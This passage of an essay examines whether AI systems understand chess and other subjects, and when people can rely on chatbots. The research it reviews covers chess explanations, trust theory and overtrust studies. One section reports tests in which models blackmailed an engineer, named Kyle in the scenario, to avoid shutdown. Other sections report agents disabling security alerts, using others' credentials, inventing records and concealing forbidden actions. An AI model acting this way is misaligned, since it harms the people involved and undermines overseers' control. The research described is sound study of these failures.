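The ranges cover three styles of explanation: brief, step-by-step and written for a learner. GPT-4.1-mini found the right move in only about 8% of the puzzles, so its explanations could hardly have led a reader to the right move much more often. The experiment does show that an explanation can be coherent even when it supports a bad move. In one puzzle the model moved from e5 to e6 when the solution was d5 to e4, and the decoder correctly identified e6 as the recommended move from the masked explanation.

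The 38–40% figure probably overstates how much the explanations convey, because GPT-4.1-mini was decoding its own text and may have chosen the same move again from the position alone. Parfenova checked for this with the other two decoders on 50 of the puzzles. Llama named GPT-4.1-mini's move 5% of the time when given only the position, 7% when also given the masked explanation, and 68% when given the full explanation. Most of the information about the move was therefore in the words that named it, and the reasons added very little.

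Recoverability can't prove whether an explanation is faithful. It can be low because the masking also deleted real reasons, such as the square that a king needs to reach, and it can be high because someone invented a reason that fits the move perfectly. But the explanations also had an effect that the explainer's choice of move can't account for. When Parfenova gave another model a position with an explanation written in good chess language but taken from a different puzzle, the correct move was among the model's top three choices 26% of the time, down from 42% with no explanation.

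Chess vocabulary in an explanation was also a poor sign that the move was good. In pawn endings, decoders recovered 55% of the moves whose explanations mentioned an idea typical of such endings, such as a race to promote a pawn, but only 26% of the others. The moves were right 14% of the time when the explanation mentioned such an idea and 11% of the time when it didn't. GPT-4.1-mini is a weak player by current standards, so these rates may not apply to the newest chatbots.

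### Ideas that fail in the next position

Stronger models have trouble with a different test. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) examines whether the idea in an explanation still works in positions the model hasn't seen. The test starts with a position from a master game, Stockfish's best move, and a weaker alternative. Stockfish then plays on from each move, which produces some boards where the advantage remains and others where it is gone. The model sees four boards of each kind and has to name an idea that explains the difference.

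The model writes its idea as a short program that returns true or false for any board, so a computer can test it on 24 new boards. In eight of these, the player still has the advantage. In another eight, the player chose the weaker move. In the last eight, the player played the best move first but lost the advantage through a later mistake. The score is the lowest of the success rates on the three groups.

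In one case the idea was "Black has a pawn on d6". It separated the boards that followed the best move from those that followed the weaker one, but the pawn was still on d6 after the later mistakes had lost the advantage. An idea that is right about all of the first 16 boards and wrong about all of the last eight scores 0%, because it identifies something that happened to accompany the advantage rather than what the advantage consisted of.

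GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 6.2% over 100 positions and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. The best of the eight models tested reached 17.3%. For one position, Fable 5's idea was that White's queen stood on d1 and Black's on a5. The test is hard because eight boards differ in many accidental ways and the models never saw an example of a later mistake. Human players haven't taken it, so we don't know how many of them would also choose a superficial idea.

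Press and Golubev then improved the scores without retraining the models. In their method, BinProp, a model proposes an idea, a program tests it on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions, and the model sees the result before trying again. The model makes 100 attempts in all. BinProp keeps an idea if it is true more often of winning positions than of losing ones. Being ahead in material, for example, is true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. To explain a particular move, BinProp chooses the ideas it kept that best fit the move. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 20.5% and Fable 5's to 29.6%.

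Fable 5 went from the worst of the eight models to the best, so its first explanations were a poor measure of the ideas it could produce. Its initial failure looks like one of performance more than of competence. But the testing explains some of the improvement, because a model that can try 100 ideas and learn which ones fail doesn't need to judge them well itself. The method also raised the scores of all eight models in Go, where direct prompting had produced ideas as narrow as three black stones on one fixed stretch of the board.

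Fifteen titled chess players compared the two kinds of explanation without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 60% of 232 choices, though the margin of error just includes an even split. When two players judged the same pair of explanations, they agreed only 63% of the time, which is a good reason to test explanations in other ways too.

Press and Golubev state that the score measures whether an idea distinguishes good positions from bad ones, not whether it is faithful to the engine's internal reasoning.

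### Giving a silent engine a voice

Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, a single system meant to produce both good moves and good explanations. It joins Leela's chess network to SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion weights and little knowledge of chess. Leela's network has 240 million weights and plays at a nearly superhuman level even without search, but it outputs only move probabilities and the chances of winning, drawing and losing. New connecting layers let the language model use Leela's activations for all 64 squares whenever it produces a token. The activations from Leela's layer *i* enter the language model just before its layer 2*i*, so the language model has access to Leela's early processing of a position as well as its final results.

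The training had three stages:

1. The language model learned to read Leela's activations. Both original networks stayed frozen, and only the connecting layers and some new tokens for pieces and squares changed. The training questions had answers that a program could check, such as which piece stands on a square, where it can move, and what the board would look like after up to eight more moves. On the hardest kind of question, about the possibilities on a future board, the system was right 96% of the time.
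2. QUEEN learned what an explanation looks like from about 8,600 examples by GPT-5.6 Sol, after Bhaskar and colleagues had removed those that recommended bad or illegal moves. At this point its rating was 1782.
3. QUEEN improved by looking ahead. It named three promising moves and analysed the position after each one. Another language model merged the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, and QUEEN trained on the result unless Stockfish found that its line of play was worse than the one QUEEN had first suggested. It went through seven rounds of this.

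The third stage resembles AlphaZero's training, with written explanations in place of numbers. QUEEN's rating rose to 2697, slightly below the median Grandmaster and over 600 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had taught it the format. The rating fell by 105 points in one round and then recovered, but this may have been chance, since each estimate came from 32 games.

A GPT-5.6 Sol judge rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Its conceptual coherence rating covers whether an explanation uses chess ideas correctly and gives the real purpose of each move.

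| System | Estimated rating | Puzzles where the first move was not a mistake | Conceptual coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 2.94 |

QUEEN plays best but has the lowest score for its use of chess ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and ranked itself first, which is suspect, but it also ranked Gemini and the much weaker Luna above QUEEN. QUEEN's explanations can contain elementary errors. In one sample, it describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", though black knights start on b8 and g8.

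Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that false descriptions remain after the second language model merges the analyses, and then enter the next round of training. Stockfish can reject QUEEN's bad moves during training, but nothing corrects its false descriptions.

### Does QUEEN understand chess?

Bhaskar and colleagues tested what each part contributes by removing some parts and repeating the first two stages of training. Without Leela, the language model received the same position as text and lost all 32 of its games. With Leela connected but without the questions about the board, it also lost every game. Leela supplies the chess skill, but the language model can use Leela's activations only after learning to read them.

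QUEEN does more than copy Leela's move and make up an explanation for it. In 1,000 positions where at least five moves were about equally good, it chose a different move from Leela's 53.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence of independent judgment than it may seem, because choosing the second of five good moves barely weakens QUEEN's play, and its assessment of those moves may still come from Leela. Leela alone also plays better than QUEEN, so some of what Leela calculates is lost in the conversion into words.

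On a model-based account, Leela has the better claim to understand chess positions, because experiments on its look-ahead found that its network represents future moves and uses them. QUEEN's language model, SmolLM3, depends on these representations, but it does more than a chatbot that sends a position to an engine and repeats the reply. It can say which pieces would attack a square after several more moves, which is a simple case of knowing what would happen if things were different. On an ability-based account, Leela and SmolLM3 can do something together that neither can do alone, because Leela can't describe a plan and SmolLM3 can't find one. If anything understands chess well enough to discuss it, the whole system does, though it understands moves much better than the ideas people use to talk about them.

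It is less clear whether QUEEN's explanations reflect how it chooses its moves. In the sample explanation, QUEEN names its best move in the second paragraph and then compares it with two alternatives. A language model produces its text in order, so the written comparison can't have helped it choose the move. The connected networks may have made the same comparison internally before QUEEN wrote the first word, but Bhaskar and colleagues didn't test this.

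### Intuition first, reasons afterwards

Human experts often do the same thing. A master may see a strong move at once and work out the reasons later, and nobody concludes that the master doesn't understand chess. Oran Kelly of Google DeepMind makes a similar comparison for chatbots in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026), writing that they use pattern recognition and "intuition" to narrow down the possible moves, which "mirrors human play". Kelly adds that their written thoughts refer to familiar ideas such as pawn structure and king safety.

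There is good reason to doubt that understanding requires faithful explanations. If a chess master can understand a move when the reasons they give didn't cause them to play it, so can a machine. Experts can also share what they understand without words, as when grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's concepts from positions and moves alone.

The reply doesn't excuse wrong explanations. A master's reasons usually survive questioning, no matter when the master thought of them. A master can say how the opponent would punish a different move, and can recognise that a reason no longer applies once a pawn has moved. The low scores Press and Golubev report suggest that chatbots often can't do this when simply asked for an explanation, though nobody can say how large the gap is without human scores. Familiar ideas in a model's written thoughts are also weak evidence of understanding, because GPT-4.1-mini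 mentioned the right sort of idea for pawn endings and still chose the wrong move most of the time.

There is little direct evidence about comparable human explanations. Parfenova compared the models' text with three recordings of people thinking aloud over chess positions and two online commentaries. The people hedged more and used expressions like "here" and "in front of", while the models wrote longer sentences with more exact squares and moves. The people who thought aloud also mentioned moves and then changed their minds. But there were few recordings, the positions were different, and speech looks less finished than writing, so the comparison can't establish whose explanations are more faithful.

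Follow-up questions make an explanation a better test of understanding. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot understands why a chess move works can ask whether it would still work with the pawn on d7 instead of d6, then check the answer with an engine. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice have no comparable way to check its answers, and they may find a fluent explanation convincing even if it would fail such a test.

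## Does reliance require that the system understand?

Someone who can't check a chatbot's answer still has to decide whether to act on it. Reliance doesn't always require understanding, since people depend every day on bridges, thermometers and aspirin. But most people would rather take advice from a person who understands the subject, and it seems natural to expect the same of a machine.

### Trust and reliance

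In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, which is more than relying on them. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used them as a clock. If Kant had slept in, he might have disappointed the neighbours, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they were counting on his routine and not on any concern for them. Someone who tells a friend a secret is counting on the friend's goodwill, and is let down if the friend reveals the secret.

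Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses distinctions of this kind against an expert group set up by the European Commission, which held that people should be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. He compares three accounts of trust. In all three, if A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, believes that B is competent, and is vulnerable if B doesn't. The rational account requires nothing more, so B's motive doesn't matter. The affective account adds that A expects B to act out of goodwill, and the normative account adds that A expects B to honour a commitment. B can betray A only if B has motives of these kinds.

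Ryan accepts that AI can satisfy the rational account. A passenger can be confident in a self-driving car, believe that it drives well and be very vulnerable to its mistakes. But he thinks AI has no emotions and that nobody can hold it responsible for what it does, so it can offer neither goodwill nor commitment. He concludes that the rational account describes reliance, not trust, and that people who talk of trusting AI mistake what kind of thing it is. This mistake also shifts responsibility away from developers and users, for example when a patient feels betrayed by hospital software that missed a tumour.

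The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh is more willing to speak of trust in machines. He thinks that machines can appear to us as something like other people, and that this is enough for "quasi trust", whatever the machines are really like. Ryan calls this misplaced trust. Climbers also talk of trusting a rope without supposing that it cares about them, but this is harmless because nobody is tempted to think it does, whereas a chatbot produces sentences that sound caring. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, also want AI ethics to move beyond the idea of trustworthiness.

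Ryan was writing about systems built for a single task, but some developers now try to give chatbots a stable character. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a "constitution", a statement of how Claude should behave and why. A user may therefore think Claude *ought* not to deceive them, as well as predict that it won't. This is closer to the normative account than a person's reliance on a self-driving car is. But Ryan's point about responsibility still applies, because someone Claude deceives can only take the complaint to Anthropic.

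The goodwill account implies that trust requires understanding, at least of other people's dependence. Ryan quotes the philosopher Karen Jones, who says that the trusted person is moved by the thought that somebody is counting on them, and nobody can be moved by that thought without understanding it. Reliance does not itself require such understanding. Jones also allows for various ways of relying on things that involve neither trust nor distrust, so a person can refuse to trust AI in her sense and still use it.

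DuVall's (2026) master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, reaches a similar position by considering testimony. Suppose a new neighbour says the main road is closed. Philosophers disagree about whether the hearer needs positive reasons to think the neighbour reliable or only needs to lack reasons for doubt. DuVall argues that on either view, or a mixture of the two, a language model's word alone doesn't justify a belief. DuVall also argues that a model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances, even though it doesn't understand anything. If DuVall is right, users need a way to recognise those circumstances.

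### When relying pays off

Suppose that an answer has probability *p* of being right. Acting on it brings a benefit B if it is right and a harm H if it is wrong, both measured against what the person would otherwise have done. On average, acting gains pB − (1 − p)H, which is more than zero when

p > H / (B + H).

Someone's printer keeps printing on both sides of the paper, and a chatbot suggests changing a setting. If the suggestion is right, it saves ten minutes with the manual, and if it is wrong, it wastes two. Trying it saves time on average if the chance that it is right is above 2 / (10 + 2), or about 17%, so even a rather poor adviser is worth trying.

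Suppose someone on blood thinners asks a chatbot whether a new painkiller is safe for them, and it says yes. A correct answer saves them a 20-minute call to a pharmacist, but after a wrong one they may bleed badly. If the harm from a wrong "yes" is equivalent, on average, to losing 2,000 hours, or 120,000 minutes, the threshold is 120,000 / 120,020, or about 99.98%. The chatbot would have to give fewer than one wrong "yes" in 6,000. The figure of 2,000 hours is a guess, but even one ten times smaller would allow only one error in about 600, so the sensible choice is to call the pharmacist.

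Understanding does not appear in either calculation. Whether the system understands printers or painkillers matters to the user only as evidence about *p*, the chance that it is right about this particular question. That chance may differ a great deal from the system's average score.

### The argument for requiring understanding

In high-stakes cases, then, the user needs good evidence that *p* is high. An argument that many people find persuasive says that past results can't provide it:

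1. A record of good results supports relying on a system only in cases like those in the record.
2. Once people put the system to use, it meets other cases.
3. A system that understands its subject will do well in those other cases too.
4. So relying on a system beyond its record requires evidence that it understands.

Chen and colleagues note that people often discover the limitations of AI systems only after real failures, for example in healthcare and legal decisions, and they think a clearer idea of understanding would improve testing. They also suggest that examining a system's internals as well as its scores can give researchers reason to expect that an ability extends beyond the cases anyone has tried.

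Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing except understanding could justify reliance in new cases.

### What a thousand wins establish

A Go program that has won 1,000 games in a row could still have a true loss rate above zero. If it loses 0.3% of its games, its chance of winning 1,000 in a row is 0.997^1000 ≈ 5%, and at higher loss rates the chance is smaller. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the loss rate is at most about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of cases without an error. Establishing a rate below one in 6,000, the threshold in the painkiller question, at the same confidence level would take about 18,000 answers to similar questions without a single wrong "yes".

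The calculation assumes that future games are a random draw from the same mixture as the past ones. Wu estimated that the large rings of stones that KataGo misjudges turn up in fewer than 0.1% of games. If they turned up in exactly 0.1% and KataGo lost every one of those games, it would still have a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of going undefeated in 1,000 ordinary games, and the 0.3% limit would be correct. But in one match against the opponent trained to build the ring, KataGo lost 973 of 1,000 games.

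Before those games were played, it would have been hard to tell that they were unlike the ones in the record. The adversary played at a beginner's level, so anyone sorting opponents by strength would have put it among the harmless ones. A user may therefore not know where the record stops applying, which makes the first premise more worrying than it sounds.

Ordinary AI testing has the same limit. Chen and colleagues explain that many tests draw their questions from the same source as the training data. A good score on these tests shows that the system can handle questions it hasn't seen, but not that it can handle questions of a different kind. Many newer tests include unusual cases, which is an improvement, but they are limited to the cases people think of.

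#### Language models in use

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a language model in every situation it might encounter. The company therefore relies on fixed tests, observation of models doing real work, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave.

Each method leaves gaps. A model may recognise a fixed test as a test and act differently, and better models are better at spotting details that look artificial. OpenAI expected this to make results look too good. In one study, however, the models most prone to this kind of second-guessing respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for choosing between models. But the error rate they gave was wrong, and a user needs the actual rate to apply the threshold.

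Real use can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. One of OpenAI's agents switched off security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, also applied to the alerts. But rare failures may take a long time to appear. The agents that search for failures work somewhat as Wang's team did against KataGo. Their findings have included models using other people's credentials to finish a task and inventing replacement records without telling the user. A search that finds nothing is better evidence than an equal number of ordinary conversations, but how much better depends on the quality of the search.

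OpenAI also warns that evidence that supports confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A track record applies to a particular version of a system in a particular setup. Companies replace chatbots every few months, so a chatbot may be retired before its record is long enough for the painkiller question.

### A breast-screening trial

Sometimes the new cases do resemble the old ones. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly divided about 106,000 women at breast screening into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as usual. In the other, an AI system first scored the X-rays for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the X-rays with the highest scores, and one radiologist read each of the others.

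Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms.

The case for using the system did not depend on whether it understands breast cancer. The women were ordinary participants in a screening programme, and its future participants will mostly be like them. Nobody had to know in advance which image features would confuse the system, because a large sample of ordinary patients includes confusing images in roughly their usual proportion. The argument's second premise, that the system will meet different cases in use, is therefore nearly false here.

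Radiologists, who understand breast cancer, read every image in both groups, so their understanding can't explain the difference between the groups. But their involvement means the trial supports relying on the system only together with a radiologist.

The results have other limits. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have made the women ill, so it isn't clear how many lives the system would save. And the trial gives little support for using the system on a very different population, or with X-ray machines that produce images of a different quality. A hospital that wanted to do this could run another trial or compare the system's results with radiologists' for a while, without having to settle whether the system understands.

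### Proofs checked by computer

Relying on a computer-checked proof doesn't even require a track record. The small core program that checks proofs in Lean doesn't know what a prime number is. If the program accepts a proof, the proof's source doesn't matter, whether that was a mathematician or a language model that usually gets things wrong.

Reliable checking also changes the threshold. If the checker catches every wrong answer, the harm H disappears and only the cost *c* of an attempt and its check remains. Trying is then worthwhile when pB > c, or p > c/B. In October, OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the open problems it attempted. At that rate, the attempts pay off if a solution is worth more than about 17 times the cost of one attempt and its check. The same success rate would be dangerous in an adviser on painkillers, where wrong answers can cause harm.

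The core program might still contain a bug, although specialists have examined it closely. The more practical danger is that the statement in Lean doesn't mean what people think it means, so the proof correctly proves something else. Someone who understands the mathematics has to read the statement, which is feasible because it is much shorter than the proof.

The Riemann hypothesis shows that whether we can rely on a result is a separate question from whether the system that produced it understands it. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. On Wilkenfeld's view this may be evidence of understanding, though some of the cutting may have been routine. Either way, mathematicians had good reason to rely on the result before the cut, because the long version was just as correct.

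A defender of the argument can reply that these examples still involve understanding. People understand how Lean's core program works, and statisticians understand why a random trial is informative. This seems right, and it suggests a better principle, that somebody, though not necessarily the system itself, has to understand why the evidence supports relying on the system.

Both methods have a narrow range. A program can check a proof, which is far easier than finding one, but no program checks advice about a divorce. A trial works for a system that does one job for one population, whereas people ask chatbots about almost anything. The argument for requiring understanding is strongest for such open-ended use, because nobody can sample the full range of questions in advance and programs can't check most of the answers.

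### Systems that understand and still go wrong

Even there, the argument depends on the claim that understanding carries over to new cases, and the value of that claim depends on what understanding means. On an ability-based account, doing well in new cases is part of understanding, so the claim is true by definition. But then showing that the system understands just means showing that it does well in new cases, which is what the user needed to establish in the first place. On a model-based account, the claim is substantive, because it says that a system with the right internal model will also get the right results. That is often true, but there are exceptions. For example, Leela's chess network calculated winning moves and then rejected them in favour of safer ones.

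A system's understanding can also have limits, as EQUATION's does with feathers, and a user would still need evidence about particular kinds of cases to find those limits.

A system can also understand a situation very well, make no errors, and still use its understanding for something its user doesn't want. Understanding can make such a system more dangerous, just as a fraudster who understands pensions is more dangerous than one who doesn't.

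Anthropic has tested its models for behaviour of this kind in made-up scenarios. In one, an AI model with access to a company's email has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that the company is about to shut it down and that Kyle, the employee responsible, is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample of the reasoning that led to such a threat, which shows that the model followed the situation well. It worked out that the affair gave it leverage over Kyle and that using it might count as blackmail, then went ahead because a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its goal.

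Such a model may not understand why blackmail is wrong, but human blackmailers often do, so even an excellent grasp of ethics wouldn't guarantee good conduct. Anyone who relies on a system to act for them needs evidence about what it tends to pursue as well as what it understands.

### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 models behaved this way because their safety training had gaps. The training consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model only talks to a user. That had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but it didn't carry over well to models that read email and use other software. A good record in chat was therefore a poor guide to how the models would behave in those tasks.

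They then compared ways of fixing the problem in Claude Sonnet 4. The obvious method was to write thousands of scenarios resembling the test and train the model on examples of an AI declining the unethical option. In a second version, the AI also explained its ethical reasons. In a third, a user rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The team measured how often the model misbehaved, on average, in three tests that tempted it to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

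| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, AI declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, AI declines and gives reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind, but more of them | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, although they used about one twenty-eighth of the text and looked much less like the test. The model trained on them also did best on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, is an example of the danger of training on test-like scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training hadn't included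 such scenarios.

The results fit the idea that this is LOOK-UP and EQUATION again, with one model storing the right responses and another learning the principle behind them, but they don't establish it. In preparing the advice examples, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite every answer to bring it closer to the constitution, and without this step misbehaviour rose to 19%. So advice about dilemmas isn't enough, and the quality of the answers matters a lot, for reasons they say they don't fully understand. The "reasons" were also explanations addressed to the user. A model could learn to produce such explanations while something else determined what it did, as seems to happen with explanations of chess moves, though in this case the model's behaviour changed too.

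Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside its models, are less optimistic about such training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He wrote this in December, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, and mentions that in the meantime Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

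*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers evidence on the other side. In the study, AI agents designed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But these were well-known problems with existing tests, and a new test for deception differs much less from the tests the agents used than a situation nobody has imagined would.

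These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues found that one training method carried over better than another, while Lindsey questions whether any of them carries over far enough. A user could accept both and still not know how often the model would misbehave in their own office. The 1% in the table doesn't measure that rate, because the tests, unlike most ordinary work, were designed to tempt the model.

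Lindsey adds that it is becoming harder to find out by reading what models write. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which is one reason his team now wants to monitor models' activations directly.

A user who can't estimate *p* can still reduce H. Suppose an assistant saves five minutes by writing an email. If it can only draft, a bad draft wastes a minute of the user's time, and the threshold is 1 / (5 + 1), or about 17%. If it can send the email, and a bad one takes five hours to put right, the threshold is 300 / 305, or about 98%. The model and its understanding are the same in both cases, but the threshold is much lower when somebody reads the email before it goes out.

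## How people come to trust AI too much or too little

Overtrust means relying on an AI system where it isn't reliable enough, and undertrust means rejecting it where it is reliable enough. A person who checks an AI system's emails before they go out is only useful if they notice the bad ones, but some people approve nearly everything. Others stop using a good system after one silly mistake.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

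Researchers can measure overtrust as the share of wrong advice that people accept, and undertrust as the share of right advice that they reject. For example, if an AI system advises someone on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right about 80 of them, researchers would measure overtrust on the 20 wrong answers and undertrust on the 80 right ones.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
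| Advice is right | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Advice is wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

This user's overtrust rate is 14/20, or 70%, and their undertrust rate is 16/80, or 20%. They accept 78% of the system's advice, and 80% of all its advice is right, so their general level of trust looks almost perfect. But they accept wrong advice nearly as often as right advice. They end up with 64 + 6 = 70 correct answers, and would have had 80 if they had accepted everything. Raising or lowering their trust across the board would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other. To reduce both, the user has to get better at telling right advice from wrong.

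In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them an answer attributed to ChatGPT, and let them change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time, roughly as often as the participants' own first answers. It contradicted the first answer on 38.6% of questions, and people switched in 58.3% of those cases. Participants' accuracy barely changed, from 62.7% to 63.1%.

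When a question has two options, every switch either corrects a mistake or creates one. If we treat the averages as describing one typical person answering 100 questions, the advice contradicted about 19 wrong first answers and 19 right ones, and the person switched on about 11 of each. They therefore accepted about 60% of the helpful corrections and 57% of the harmful ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

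People didn't become more selective with practice either. They accepted 57% of contradictory advice in the first half of the task and 60% in the second, and those who happened to get more accurate advice weren't noticeably more willing to take it. Colombatto and colleagues caution that 40 questions may be too few for such learning to appear.

### Seeing a mind behind the words

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. Its rules were very simple, yet some users confided in it. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the ELIZA effect, named after this program, as a tendency to form emotional connections with AI systems as a by-product of attributing human characteristics and mental states to them.

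People naturally infer that a system understands when it replies sensibly to a new question, because until recently only people could do that. This inference is also hard to suppress. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals even to systems they acknowledge have none. They do this most consistently when the system produces language and responds to what they do.

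People attribute thinking to chatbots much more readily than feeling. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, surveyed 529 people, who rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, though below adults. For experience, which includes feelings, they rated it below everything except robots. Colombatto and colleagues found the same division. On a scale from 1 to 100, their participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for capacities such as memory and reasoning, and 12 for capacities such as happiness and fear. Asked whether ChatGPT is conscious, 43% chose the lowest possible rating, and the average was 22.

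If the ELIZA effect causes overtrust, people who see more of a mind in ChatGPT should take more of its advice. In this experiment, that was true only of intelligence. People who rated ChatGPT ten points higher on intelligence took roughly three percentage points more of its advice. People who attributed more experience to it, such as emotions, took slightly less of its advice, perhaps because they thought of emotional advisers as unpredictable. People who rated it as more conscious were more likely to say that they trusted it in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to switch to its answers (−0.10).

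These are correlations, so a third factor, such as enthusiasm for technology, may explain some of them. People also don't need emotional understanding from an adviser on population figures, so the results might differ for advice about a marriage. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, studied more than 2,000 conversations between people and language models. They found that perceptions of trust rose with a model's competence, warmth and cognitive empathy, which is the ability to recognise what somebody else is thinking or feeling. But this is reported trust, which was a poor guide to what people did in the population task.

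### Expecting the same things to be easy

A second cause of overtrust, even among people who don't believe chatbots have feelings, is the assumption that anyone who can solve the hard problems in a subject can also solve the easy ones. This assumption works for people but not for language models, whose abilities the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "jagged".

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people expect AI to find the same problems hard that people do, a tendency they call human projection. They used 414 mathematics problems from an international school test and measured a problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%, but the problems people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. For every 10 points of extra difficulty, participants lowered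 their estimate of a person's chance of success by 6.5 points and ChatGPT's by 3.2, although the right adjustment for ChatGPT was about zero. They also raised their opinion of ChatGPT more after seeing it solve a hard problem than after seeing it solve an easy one.

In another of their experiments, projection cost participants money. People made 60 choices between handing a problem to a human and handing it to an AI system, learned each time whether their pick had succeeded, and earned a small bonus if it had. The problems came in two colours:

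| | Human succeeds | AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Blue problems (easy for people) | 78% | 66% |
| Green problems (hard for people) | 23% | 66% |

At the end, participants chose whether the human or the AI should do ten more problems of each colour. Giving the blue ones to the human and the green ones to the AI yields an average of 14.4 correct answers (7.8 + 6.6), compared with 13.2 if the AI does them all. After 60 rounds of feedback, a third of the people who worked with a human-like AI still gave it all the problems. Dreyfuss and Raux think these people saw the AI do much better on the hard problems, concluded that it was more able, and assumed that it was also better at the easy ones.

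People tend to expect AI to share their preferences, as well as to find the same things difficult. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, a laboratory experiment from 2025, participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems. The score is 0 if the average prediction equals the average human choice and 1 if it equals GPT-4o's choice. For example, if people would pick 40 on average and GPT-4o would pick 90, an average prediction of 45 would score 0.1. The scores were between 0.08 and 0.20 on every problem, so participants mostly predicted that GPT-4o would choose as people do.

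#### Why a better model can do worse in use

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from one answer to another. They asked people how likely a language model was to get one question right, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgments, covering 79 kinds of task from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer made no difference to the estimate for the other. A program trained on the judgments predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one, so mistakes changed people's estimates more often than successes did.

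Their framework explains how a more capable model can be less useful. In one of their examples, model A can only do arithmetic, and model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has ten questions of each of the three types. After a short trial, they conclude that A can only do arithmetic and give it just those ten questions, which it gets right. They conclude that B is good at mathematics and give it all 30, of which it gets 20 right. B is more capable, but a third of its answers are wrong because the user overestimates it.

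To test whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations fitted eight of them, using

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where b is the person's belief that the model will answer correctly, y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and α measures how much worse it is to rely on a wrong answer than to miss a right one. Such a person should rely on the model when b is at least α/(1 + α). This is the threshold H/(B + H) for acting on advice, with α = H/B.

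When the threshold was 50%, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models (0.569). At 99%, it scored lowest (0.379), and the much weaker Alpaca scored highest (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

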